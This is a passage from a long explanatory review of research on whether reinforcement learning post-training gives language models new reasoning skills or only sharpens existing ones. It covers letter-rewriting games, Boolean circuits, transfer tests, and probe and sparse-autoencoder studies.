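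| *p* at the start | Success after choosing A | Success after choosing B | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | Always A, always right |
| 0.3 | 30% | 35% | Always B, right half the time |

In the second row, the model initially produces the perfect solution in 9% of its attempts, but training still eliminates it, so some early success is not always enough for the model to learn the solution.

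The advantage can also be too small to use. Suppose the model reads a row of 1s and −1s and has to multiply a hidden selection of them. A wrong selection still gives the right product half the time, so a right decision about one number helps only if every other decision is also right. With ten numbers and a model that decides at random, a right decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.1%, and each additional number halves that advantage. The models that guessed among eleven symbols in *Select and Improve* may have had a similar problem.

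The theory's count of updates leaves out the search for a correct answer, which is where Qu's models failed. The theory assumes that the model trains only on correct answers and keeps sampling until it finds one. Kong and colleagues include the search in their own analysis, which requires that the model sometimes produces the useful step and that answers with that step succeed more often than answers without it.

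### Tasks, supervised data or sampling?

Experiments on string functions alone have given both results, so differences between tasks do not explain the conflict well. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, a small model learned chains of one and two functions, then was trained with reinforcement learning directly on chains of five. Even with twice the sampling budget of the successful run, it never sampled a correct answer, so it earned no reward.

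In that run, the researchers first fine-tuned the model briefly on five-function answers assembled from its own single-step predictions. Only 77% of these answers were correct, yet reinforcement learning then improved the model steadily. The fine-tuning used no outside solutions, so it probably helped mainly by making correct chains common enough to earn rewards.

The two conflicting studies used very different amounts of data. For the earlier supervised training, Yuan's team used well over 100,000 examples, while *Select and Improve* used 2,048. For reinforcement learning, each training set that a member of Yuan's team shares on Hugging Face, a site for models and datasets, has 500,000 problems, while *Select and Improve* used 1,024. But quantity alone cannot explain the conflict, because Qu's three models had the same supervised training on F and G, and only Gemma learned to combine them.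 The content of the data matters more, since a few hundred mixed examples taught the combination when near-perfect command of both parts had not been enough.

The evidence best supports the third explanation, that learning depends on how often the model samples a full solution. Nine of Qu's eighteen starting models solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts, and all nine improved with reinforcement learning. Of the nine that solved none, only Gemma improved, and it had solved a few of the training problems.

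This explanation also accounts for Yuan's success. Without practice on pairs, Yuan's models already solved about 5% of three-function problems, though some of these successes came from functions that leave the text unchanged. At that rate, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one correct answer, and pairs are easier than triples. Qu cites Yuan's experiment as an example of the composition-limited regime, but judging by these figures, it is closer to amplification.

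A full solution here must follow a working procedure, because the model earned rewards for lucky answers in the finite-field experiment but learned nothing from them. Supervised examples of short chains are one way to make full solutions more frequent, which would explain why two-part examples made such a difference.

The evidence is incomplete because these studies made full solutions more frequent by changing the supervised training, which may have had other effects. A cleaner test would take one of Qu's failed Qwen models, unchanged, and give it many more rollouts to see whether it succeeds.

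## What does a new strategy look like when every step can be checked?

Counting correct answers does not show how a model reached them. In the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Llama may also have learned to work through nested calls during pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided both problems in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model from scratch on data they had generated, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then trained it by reinforcement learning and used a program to check every step it wrote.

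### A game of rewriting letters

The game uses an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter stands for one to three strings of two to six letters, and no two letters share a string. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction replaces a string with its letter. Suppose a stands for bc, b for dff and c for ae. The model can contract the word dffae to bae, then to bc, and finally to a.

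To make the pretraining data, a program starts with a random word and makes 5 to 50 random moves. It writes each move on its own line, giving the word before, the rule and the word after. For example, the line `fendka | 0 1 C b>fe | bndka` contracts fe to b, and the next move in that chain expands the b into sqjg. The moves have no goal, so pretraining teaches the model the individual moves but gives it no examples of working towards a particular letter.

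During reinforcement learning, a program picks a target letter and expands it repeatedly into a longer word, and the model has to contract the word back to the target. The model earns a binary reward if its lines follow the format, each line starts with the word that ended the previous one, and the last word is the target. The reward does not depend on whether each rewrite obeys the rules of the game, so an answer with an invalid step can still earn it.

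### Why hard problems need shortcuts

An answer can have at most 256 tokens. Each line contains the whole word twice, so a long solution quickly reaches the limit. At difficulty level 1, the shortest solution made of single contractions fits. At level 2 it is one contraction too long, and each level up to 5 adds one more. The model trained on levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems from level 1, and the test added levels 4 and 5.

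Above level 1, the model therefore has to fit more than one contraction into a line. A macro contraction runs a sequence of contractions together. Since ae becomes c and bc becomes a, the model can turn bae into a in one step. A parallel contraction carries out separate contractions at the same time. Either one shortens the solution for dffae:

| Method | Solution | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Single contractions | dffae → bae → bc → a | 3 |
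| With a macro contraction | dffae → bae → a | 2 |
| With a parallel contraction | dffae → bc → a | 2 |

Abdulsalam and his co-authors call any other rewrite spurious. With these three rules, turning bae into c would be spurious, because no series of contractions leads from one to the other. Every line of the pretraining data applies exactly one rule, so the data contain neither valid shortcuts nor spurious rewrites.

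### What the pretrained model could already solve

The researchers gave the pretrained model up to 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, 16 per level:

| Attempts per problem | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

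The pretrained model solved no level 4 or 5 problems in 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate on them is probably below 0.01%. At that rate, it would solve a problem within 16 attempts less than 0.2% of the time. The paper describes the trained model as solving the hard problems reliably within 16 attempts, but it shows pass@16 only as curves, without exact values. The trained model's overall score, averaged over three training runs, was still rising when training ended.

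The pretrained model also failed six of the 16 level 1 problems, even though it had room to solve them one contraction at a time. Reinforcement learning taught it, in part, to keep contracting.

The four problems that the pretrained model solved at levels 2 and 3 matter more for the sharpening view. A solution made of single contractions does not fit at those levels, so the model must have written at least one shortcut, valid or not, in each of these solutions. So it already wrote shortcuts before reinforcement learning, though very rarely.

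### From single steps to shortcuts

Early in training, successful answers consisted mainly of single contractions, which the model got better at chaining. Macro contractions started to become more common around iteration 5,000, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single contractions. Parallel contractions appeared later and kept becoming more common.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also counted the different macro rules the model used, where a rule is a pattern such as bae → a that can occur in many answers. The number of new rules per checkpoint peaked around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the model's macro contractions followed rules it had used at earlier checkpoints. This share would rise somewhat anyway, because the list of rules seen so far can only grow.

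The reuse also helps to rule out the possibility that the model jumps from the starting word to the target in one line. According to the paper's main text, the model sees only the starting word, but according to the appendix, it also sees the target. A model that knows the target could write such a line and earn the reward. The line would even pass as a valid macro contraction, because the starting word does contract to the target. A model that does not know the target could jump to a random letter, which would be right about one time in 20 and give it a 56% chance of success within 16 attempts. But the starting words vary, so these jumps would mostly appear as new rules. The trained model mostly reused old rules, which suggests that it had learned shortcuts for common pieces of a word.

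### Why rejection fine-tuning falls behind

The team trained another copy of the pretrained model by rejection fine-tuning (RFT). Yuan and colleagues had also compared the two methods, but their RFT sampled new answers only once per round. In this experiment, both methods drew four rollouts per problem from the current model and used the same problems, batch size and optimizer. RFT again learned only from the correct rollouts.

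RFT improved faster at first, especially on easy problems, but then levelled off. GRPO overtook it and kept improving, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. Less exploration does not explain why RFT fell behind. RFT also found valid macro and parallel contractions, though fewer than GRPO did, and it wrote many more spurious rewrites, which remained a large share of its attempted shortcuts throughout training. GRPO kept spurious rewrites rare.

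The explanation lies in how each method treats a rewrite that appears in both correct and wrong rollouts. Suppose that *n* of the *G* rollouts for a problem are correct, and that a given rewrite appears in *k*₊ of the correct ones and *k*₋ of the wrong ones. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all the rollouts that contain it gives

√(*n*(*G* − *n*)) × (*k*₊/*n* − *k*₋/(*G* − *n*))

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the share of correct rollouts that contain the rewrite minus the share of wrong ones. For a group of four with two correct rollouts:

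| Rollouts that contain the rewrite | GRPO's push | Effect of GRPO | Effect of RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct, no wrong | +2 | More common | More common |
| One correct, one wrong | 0 | None | More common |
| One correct, both wrong | −1 | Less common | More common |

RFT reinforces the rewrite in all three cases, because it only sees that a correct rollout contains it.

The difference would matter much less with unlimited samples. Making correct rollouts more probable makes wrong ones less probable, and the paper proves that the first small RFT update on fresh samples points, on average, in the same direction as an update that raises the expected reward. That would explain why RFT starts well. In practice, RFT trains the model to copy everything in one or two correct rollouts per problem, including the mistakes, and the next round samples from a model that has learned those mistakes.

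GRPO's comparison filters out only the false steps that tend to lead to wrong answers. If a false step earned the reward by itself, it would be more common in correct rollouts, and GRPO would reinforce it. In the letter game, a false step usually changes which letter the word can contract to, so most false steps prevent the model from getting the reward.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary RFT, which treats every action in a successful answer as equally valid, and proposes using a critic to filter individual steps. The letter game could directly test this explanation, since a program could restrict RFT to correct rollouts in which every rewrite is valid. If RFT then kept pace with GRPO, copied mistakes would be the main cause of the gap.

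### A lead over RFT without new coverage

GRPO can also beat RFT without expanding what a model can solve. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with ordinary pretraining. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers in up to seven steps and give a single number, such as how many values remain. Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 trial runs but used one fixed recipe for GRPO, so that poor tuning of RFT could not explain a lead for GRPO.

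| | Accuracy on 300 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% |
| RFT, on three sets of training problems | 65.9% to 69.6% |
| RFT in three rounds, each sampling from the latest model | 70.1% |
| GRPO, on the same three sets | 74.3% to 78.8% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 47.7% |

GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than RFT on each set. GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure, and GRPO still led when Chaudhry counted every cut-off RFT answer as correct. Sampling from the latest model in three rounds closed about 30% of the gap on one of the sets, so outdated samples explain part of it. On the set that mixed easy and hard problems, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers RFT kept came from hard problems, and most of GRPO's gain on that set was on hard test problems. A similar imbalance may have limited RFT in the letter game, where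 correct answers at the higher levels were rare.

With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, however, the starting model solved 98% and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO made the model more reliable without letting it solve more problems. The evidence for new skills in the letter game is therefore mainly the pretrained model's failures at levels 4 and 5. GRPO's lead over RFT adds little.

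### What pretraining has to supply

The researchers control the pretraining data, so they can test which parts of it the shortcuts depend on. They vary a weight, ρ, that multiplies the odds of choosing a contraction over an expansion. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the program contracts 25% of the time when ρ is 1 and 57% of the time (4 out of 7) when ρ is 4. The main experiments set ρ to 4.

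A higher ρ makes contractions more common and makes one contraction more likely to follow another. Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably learned macro or parallel contractions during reinforcement learning. With a higher ρ, these shortcuts appeared earlier and in larger numbers.

To separate the two effects, the team made another pretraining set with about the same share of contractions as the data for ρ = 2, but with fewer in a row. A model pretrained on this set behaved much like the model with ρ = 1. So the model needed to see consecutive contractions such as bae → bc → a, not just enough contractions, before reinforcement learning could teach it to skip the middle word.

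This agrees with *Select and Improve*, where a model learned to solve long chains only if its supervised data included short ones. At the other extreme, the *Interplay* experiments of Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped little on tasks that pretraining had covered heavily. Reinforcement learning seems to help most when pretraining supplies short, connected pieces of a solution but not the whole solution.

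### Boolean circuits

The pretrained model in the letter game has 12 layers and knows nothing else, so the team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B. The new task is to simplify a Boolean circuit, a series of gates that combine true or false inputs. An XOR gate, for example, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One circuit in the paper has two gates:

1. The first gate computes B XOR B, which is always false.
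2. The second computes A XOR the result of the first gate, which is always the same as A.

Removing one gate per line takes two lines. A macro step goes from A XOR (B XOR B) to A directly.

The prompts give the gates meaningless names, so the model cannot rely on what it read about XOR in pretraining, and the variable names change with every problem. The team first fine-tuned Qwen on what the gates do and on removing one gate at a time, without showing it any of the macro steps they later examined. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and limiting responses to 128 tokens. For some of the 200 test circuits, a solution that removes one gate at a time fits within that limit. For others, the model has to shorten that solution by up to four lines.

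After reinforcement learning, Qwen needed at most 16 attempts for circuits that the fine-tuned model rarely solved in 1,024. A program checked every step, and every solution with the right final answer was valid throughout. The team then counted how often the trained model used each macro step on test circuits where it applied:

| Macro step | Needed during training? | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
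| A XOR (B XOR B) → A | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| A AND (B XOR NOT B) → A | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| A OR (B XOR B) → A | No | 7 of 9 |
| (A AND B) OR A → A | No | 0 of 11 |

Because the variable names changed each time, the model cannot have memorised these steps as strings of letters. In the third row, it applies the same idea in a form that training never required, though nine circuits is a small sample.

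The last row shows a limit of this ability. In each of the first three macro steps, the inner gate has a constant result, so the model can work it out first and then remove the outer gate. In the last one, A AND B is not constant and neither gate simplifies without the other, so there seems to be no sequence of one-gate steps for the model to shorten. This last rule is standard in logic textbooks, so the model's failure to use it also suggests that its other macro steps did not come from general knowledge of Boolean algebra.

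The comparison with the fine-tuned model raises the same doubt as the string functions, since fine-tuning had taught Qwen to remove one gate per line and may have made it less likely to skip steps. The letter game avoids this problem because its model had no other training that could have suppressed the skill.

### Is a shortcut a new skill?

The trained model gained the ability to do two steps without writing down the result of the first. This macro contraction adds no knowledge about the game, since anyone who knows that ae becomes c and bc becomes a can work out that bae becomes a. Writing out both steps puts the problems at levels 4 and 5 out of reach only because of the 256-token limit, and a model with a higher limit could do so.

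*Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can also make a model's steps smaller. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3 billion parameters on chains of arithmetic (modulo 23) in which every line combined two operations. The models solved long problems with an even number of operations but did little better than chance on odd ones, which leave a single operation over. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems with an odd number of operations, from 9 to 15, and rewarded only the final answer. The models learned to split the combined steps and went on to solve much longer odd problems. Here too, the training may only have restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Still, the two studies together suggest that reinforcement learning does not inherently push models towards shortcuts, but towards whatever step size earns the reward.

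A defender of the sharpening view would say that training in the letter game made a rare behaviour common. The pretrained model already wrote occasional shortcuts, as its few successes at levels 2 and 3 show. During training, the model drew each token from its five most likely choices, so every token of a new shortcut was already in its top five when the shortcut first appeared. A level 5 problem needs enough shortcuts to save at least four lines. If the pretrained model took each of four shortcuts once in 50 opportunities, it would take all four about once in six million attempts, so its score of zero would be unsurprising.

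Abdulsalam and colleagues agree that the pretrained model had the ingredients, but they argue that complete solutions to the hardest problems were not practically available to it. They compare the change to chunking, in which people learn to treat several items as one, as chess experts do with groups of pieces. Yuan and colleagues also compare their string-function results to how people acquire skills.

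On this evidence, a macro contraction counts as a new procedure. The pretraining data contained none, the trained model uses the same ones repeatedly, and in the circuit test they work with combinations of variable names the model had not seen before. But macro contractions are a faster way to reach conclusions that the known steps already allow. When a circuit needed a simplification that the known steps could not produce, the trained model never found it.

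## Do the new skills carry over to different problems?

How far a skill carries over to different problems matters to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens skills a model already has. A model that solves only the kind of problem it trained on may have learned a narrow recipe, such as a template for one type of program. Success on different problems makes this less likely, but it does not by itself show that the skill is new, because training could also make the model use an existing general ability more often across all kinds of problems.

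### Three tests of transfer

The team behind *OMEGA* (June 2025) defined three tests of transfer, borrowing from Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. Some of the same researchers used them again in *RL Grokking Recipe*. The examples are from mathematics:

| Test | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions ("exploratory") | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
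| New combinations ("compositional") | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| A different approach ("transformative") | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make | Count the *n*-letter words that *n* − 1 copies each of a, b and c can make |

In the combined example, the polynomials are *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The first factors into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and the second into (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

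A model can solve the training problem about words by going through each possible number of c's, but that does not work when *n* is unspecified. An easier method is to count all 3^*n* strings of *n* letters and subtract the three that use only one letter.

### Programs that simulate bouncing balls

*RL Grokking Recipe*, which also contains the Manufactoria experiment, applies the three tests to programming. Each problem describes polygonal balls bouncing inside polygonal containers. The model writes a Python function that gives the position of every ball at any requested time, and a program checks these positions against a physics engine. Each of the six training families adds one complication: a spinning ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers or several balls.

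The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a binary reward on 6,000 problems at the basic level, 1,000 from each family. After about 200 steps, the success rate jumped to around 70%. The table gives the share of programs that passed every test after 300 steps:

| Problems | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level above basic) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
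| Two complications at once, basic level | 60–70% |
| Balls that repeat the same path | Near zero |

Harder scenes are faster and more crowded. In the gravity family, for example, the container shrinks from 450 metres across at the basic level to 360 at the hard level, and the ball's speed rises from 200–400 metres per second to 800–1,000, so the ball hits a wall roughly four times as often. A correct simulation should cope with more collisions, so the drop suggests that some programs that pass at the basic level are only roughly right. The checker allows this because its default tolerance is 50 pixels, which is a ninth of the width of a basic container if a pixel stands for a metre. The hard level also adds new mechanics, such as gravity that pulls at an angle, so imprecision may not be the only cause of the drop.

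The best result is on scenes that combine two complications. The starting model solved almost none of them, while the trained model solved 60–70% without having practised any, including scenes with gravity in a moving container. If the trained model handled each complication correctly 70–85% of the time, independently of the other, it would handle both 49–72% of the time, so combining them seems to add little difficulty. But the team tested combinations only at the basic level, and measured how often a single program passes. These scores can't show whether the starting model would have solved the same scenes with hundreds of attempts.

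To test whether the model could find a different approach, the team used balls that shuttle back and forth along one line. This happens, for instance, when a hexagonal container rotates exactly 60 degrees while the ball crosses it, so that each wall arrives where the last one was. A model that notices the pattern can calculate the ball's position directly. The model scored near zero, which the team attributes to the difficulty of discovering such regularities. But a correct general simulation would also give the right positions, so a model could pass without any new idea. The failure may instead come from small errors that build up over many bounces, or from the different prompt format the team used for these scenes.

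### Separate mathematical skills rarely combine

*OMEGA* reports less encouraging results. It has 40 problem generators covering six fields of mathematics and logic. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems per experiment, and reports the same patterns for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Training on the two lowest levels of difficulty carried over to harder problems, but unevenly. On logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisors, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4.

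Training did little to improve accuracy on problems that combine two skills. It raised accuracy on a geometry task about rotated polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, and accuracy on a task about patterns in random words from 6% to 22%. The combined problem for this pair is to count the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon. For most pairs, accuracy on the combined problems rose by about 6 points or less, and it did not rise at all on problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. The team concludes that models can master two skills and still be unable to use them together.

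That conclusion is too strong for the polygon pair, since a model that solves 22% of the word problems has not mastered them. The combined problem also requires working out which diagonals are parallel or perpendicular, and neither training task seems to teach that directly. The pairs also differ in how much combining they involve. In one, a circle of radius 4 moves with its centre at (*t*, *t*²), and the model must find when it first touches the horizontal axis, which means solving *t*² = 4.

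The model did worst on problems that need a different approach, where its accuracy was often 0% after training. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one of the seven sets, but the model was still using its old methods on variants simple enough for them to work.

In one case, reinforcement learning made a model worse at a variant of the problem it was trained on. The task was to find the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. The usual method is to eliminate entries step by step. Training raised accuracy on ordinary matrices by 56 points, but on matrices with a pattern, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%. One such pattern is a checkerboard of ones and zeros, which has rank 2 at any size above one because it contains only two different rows. The researchers think training can entrench a familiar method at the expense of a better one. The starting model evidently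 had the better method, or something close to it, so here reinforcement learning made a useful behaviour rarer.

### Do program parts merge more easily?

The researchers think the results differ between the ball problems and mathematics because the two require skills to be combined in different ways. In their view, a programmer can combine two skills structurally, by merging pieces of code, but a mathematician has to combine them strategically, by finding a new line of reasoning.

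The ball problems fit this description. Gravity changes the formula for the ball's flight, and a moving container changes the position of the walls, so they affect separate parts of the program. Every prompt also supplies the formulas for flight under constant acceleration and for a rebound. The model doesn't have to invent a way to combine the parts, and the computer does the arithmetic.

But the two experiments differ in much more than the subject. The ball experiment used a newer model and six times as many training problems. All six of its problem families also require the model to detect when the ball hits a wall and reflect it, so even a problem with one complication combines several steps. That may be why practice on single complications was enough in the ball experiment, while practice on single functions did little for nested ones in the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

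Evidence from *OMEGA* also points to relatedness. In the two pairs that gained most, accuracy on combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points. The gain shrank substantially when the team replaced one of the two practised skills with a neighbouring one, and it often disappeared or reversed when they replaced both. So mathematical skills can combine to some extent if the practised skills are close to what the combined problem needs. Training one model on mathematical pairs with a shared core, and on programming pairs without one, would separate the two explanations.

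### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model has lost a skill or stopped using it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) used a task in which the model's method is visible. The model reads a function's code and an output, and has to find two different strings of digits that produce that output.

Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 13. The first digit must have been 1 or 6 and the second 3 or 8, which gives four solutions. Pang and Wang call this derivation. Enumeration instead means guessing whole strings and checking each one. There are 100 two-digit strings to try and a million six-digit ones.

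They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions and tested it on others. On new functions of the same kind, it was right about 90% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its answers. They then made the problems harder in four ways:

- asking for three to six solutions
- using longer outputs
- doing both at once
- using functions whose output differs in length from the input

Asking for more solutions kept accuracy above 80%. On the other three sets, the share of answers that used derivation fell below half, and accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the length. In most failures, the model kept listing guesses until it ran out of tokens. The categories are coarse because another language model classified the answers and counted anything other than pure guessing as derivation.

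Adding an equal number of training problems with exactly one solution nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder sets and raised accuracy there substantially, while accuracy on the original kind of problem hardly changed. The added problems were less like the tests than the original ones were, since they asked for a single answer. Pang and Wang think the added problems helped because each step of a derivation is more certain when only one answer is possible. Reinforcement learning had taught the first model a sound method, but the model used it less on unfamiliar problems.

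### Training on games

A general enough skill might help on tasks that look nothing like the training tasks. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested this with games in *GlyphBench*. They drew the state of each game as a grid of text symbols and had the model choose named actions such as "move right". They trained one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 tasks that included puzzles, mazes, dungeons and arcade games. Over 100 updates, its average score on new instances of these games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, out of a maximum of 1.

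For comparison, the team trained two more copies of the model with the same method, one on 100 hard mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. All the models then answered 3,100 questions from 31 Reasoning Gym tasks, three times each, with up to about 32,000 tokens per answer:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
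| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games produced the largest gain, but its lead over mathematics training was only 1.19 points. The reported 95% interval for that lead, 0.38 to 2.02, accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, and each kind of training was run only once. The ranking also depends on the measure. Mathematics training led when answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. With three attempts per question, the mathematics-trained model solved 74.74% and the games-trained model 74.19%, a difference within the margin of error.

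The mathematics baseline may also be weak. Games supply new situations every time, whereas the 100 mathematics problems were fixed. If that model also trained for 100 updates, it trained on each problem 32 times, with 32 rollouts each time. Its training reward rose quickly and then levelled off, as it would under GRPO once the rollouts for most problems were no longer a mix of right and wrong answers.

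Part of the gain over the starting model could come from finishing more answers within the token limit. Games training cut the share of answers that reached the limit from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average answer length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Training on mathematics and programming also reduced the number of unfinished answers. Reasoning Gym is also partly familiar to a model trained on games, since eight of its 31 tasks are games. On the other 23, with about 8,000 tokens per answer, accuracy still rose from 48.5% to 58.1%.

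The gains did not extend to every benchmark. Accuracy on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.55% to 78.42%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Other studies also find that training in one area can help in another. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model trained to find counterexamples improved on four standard benchmarks, and that the gains came from the reinforcement learning stage, not the supervised stage before it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model trained only on terminal data learned to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its predictions improved by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.5 for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to external tools. The gains in the untrained areas appeared within ten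 training steps, which is easier to explain if training drew out knowledge that the model already had.

A model's initial ability also affects how far its gains carry over. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes to calculate probabilities in networks of cause and effect. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other types of question better than gains from supervised training, but only for some combinations of model size and training question, and only when the model was reasonably competent before training.

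## What changes inside the model?

The tests so far measure what a model writes. Researchers can also examine how training changes the numbers a model computes as it writes. On the sharpening view, training should leave the model's internal parts in place and change only how strongly or how often the model uses them. If reinforcement learning builds new skills, something new should appear inside the model.

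### Probes and sparse autoencoders

At every token, each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the list has 1,536 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from these activations, such as whether the last calculation was wrong. They usually score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

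Single activations rarely have a clear meaning because networks often represent more features than they have activations, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list of activations into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original list from it. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the tokens on which it is strongest. Every feature corresponds to a fixed pattern of activations, so researchers can add that pattern to switch the feature on, which they call steering, or subtract it to switch the feature off. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that researchers still disagree about how well the method works.

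### Early gains that are mostly formatting

Separately fitted autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 100 in one has no particular connection to feature 100 in another. To follow the same features through training, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* fits one autoencoder to activations pooled from 13 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saved every 50 steps from the starting model to step 600 of GRPO. The autoencoder has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

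Training substantially changed only about ten features, and it changed the last layers most. It strengthened features that respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps, and weakened features that respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting prose. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model, without training it. They marked each answer strictly, requiring the right result in the required format, and leniently, ignoring the format:

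| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering at the best strength did as well as training, but at twice that strength the model produced no correct answers under strict marking. The researchers estimate that steering recovers about 80% of the gain from training, although in these figures steering gained slightly more than training did. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the trained model's gain under lenient marking is four more correct answers.

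After the 2,000 extra steps, strict accuracy had risen from the starting model's 5.0% to 40.8%, and formatting still accounted for most of the gain. Perfect formatting alone would have brought the starting model to its lenient score of 30.0%, so about 25 points of the gain came from formatting and the other 11 from better reasoning. The earlier plateau occurred only because the learning rate was shrinking towards zero, and the researchers held it constant for the extra steps.

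The same study found that the 29 grade-school problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved were all within the base model's reach. They come from a set called GSM8K, and the base model solved most of them within eight attempts:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

This result fits the sharpening view well, but the researchers' choice of problems made a different result unlikely. They used problems that the base model got wrong in a single attempt, always choosing the most likely token, which is weak evidence that it can't solve them.

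Stronger features alone don't explain one result. The researchers identified a small set of features that are active during arithmetic. Switching them off in the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But switching the arithmetic features on in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. The trained model keeps these features active as it writes, whereas in the starting model they fade. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to sustain a calculation it could already begin, and boosting the features by a constant amount doesn't reproduce this.

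The paper's abstract also mentions a test with artificial features constructed to be new. This test would address the dispute more directly, but the paper reports no results from it.

### Error probes that do not improve

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, asked whether a model gets better at representing mistakes as it trains. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose developers released 13 checkpoints from reinforcement learning, at steps 200 to 2,600. They took the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, altered one early step in each (for instance, by adding 3 to a number) and let the model write the rest. They then trained probes to tell the altered solutions from the originals, using the activations at a later number that depended on the altered one.

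When the mistake was an added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, and the differences were within measurement error. Results were also flat for two other kinds of mistake. To check that their method could detect a change, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes reached 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changes which answer the model gives but not its reasoning.

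The curve is indeed flat, but three things limit what we can conclude from it. First, the study has no measurement from before reinforcement learning. Its earliest checkpoint is step 200, and in the Qwen study most of the change in features came within 50 steps. Second, the probes had little room to improve. When Bangera and Gupta repeated the test with more data, probes at the best layer averaged 0.983, so the model already represented these mistakes almost perfectly. Third, the behaviour they set out to explain barely changed. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or from 121 to 124 of the 128 problems tested. Bangera and Gupta limit their claim to one model and one task.

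School arithmetic may simply be the wrong place to look for new skills. A model that solves 121 of 128 problems within 256 attempts has almost nothing left to learn there except reliability. The Qwen study supports this suspicion with a comparison between training and prompting:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Starting model, shown a few worked examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
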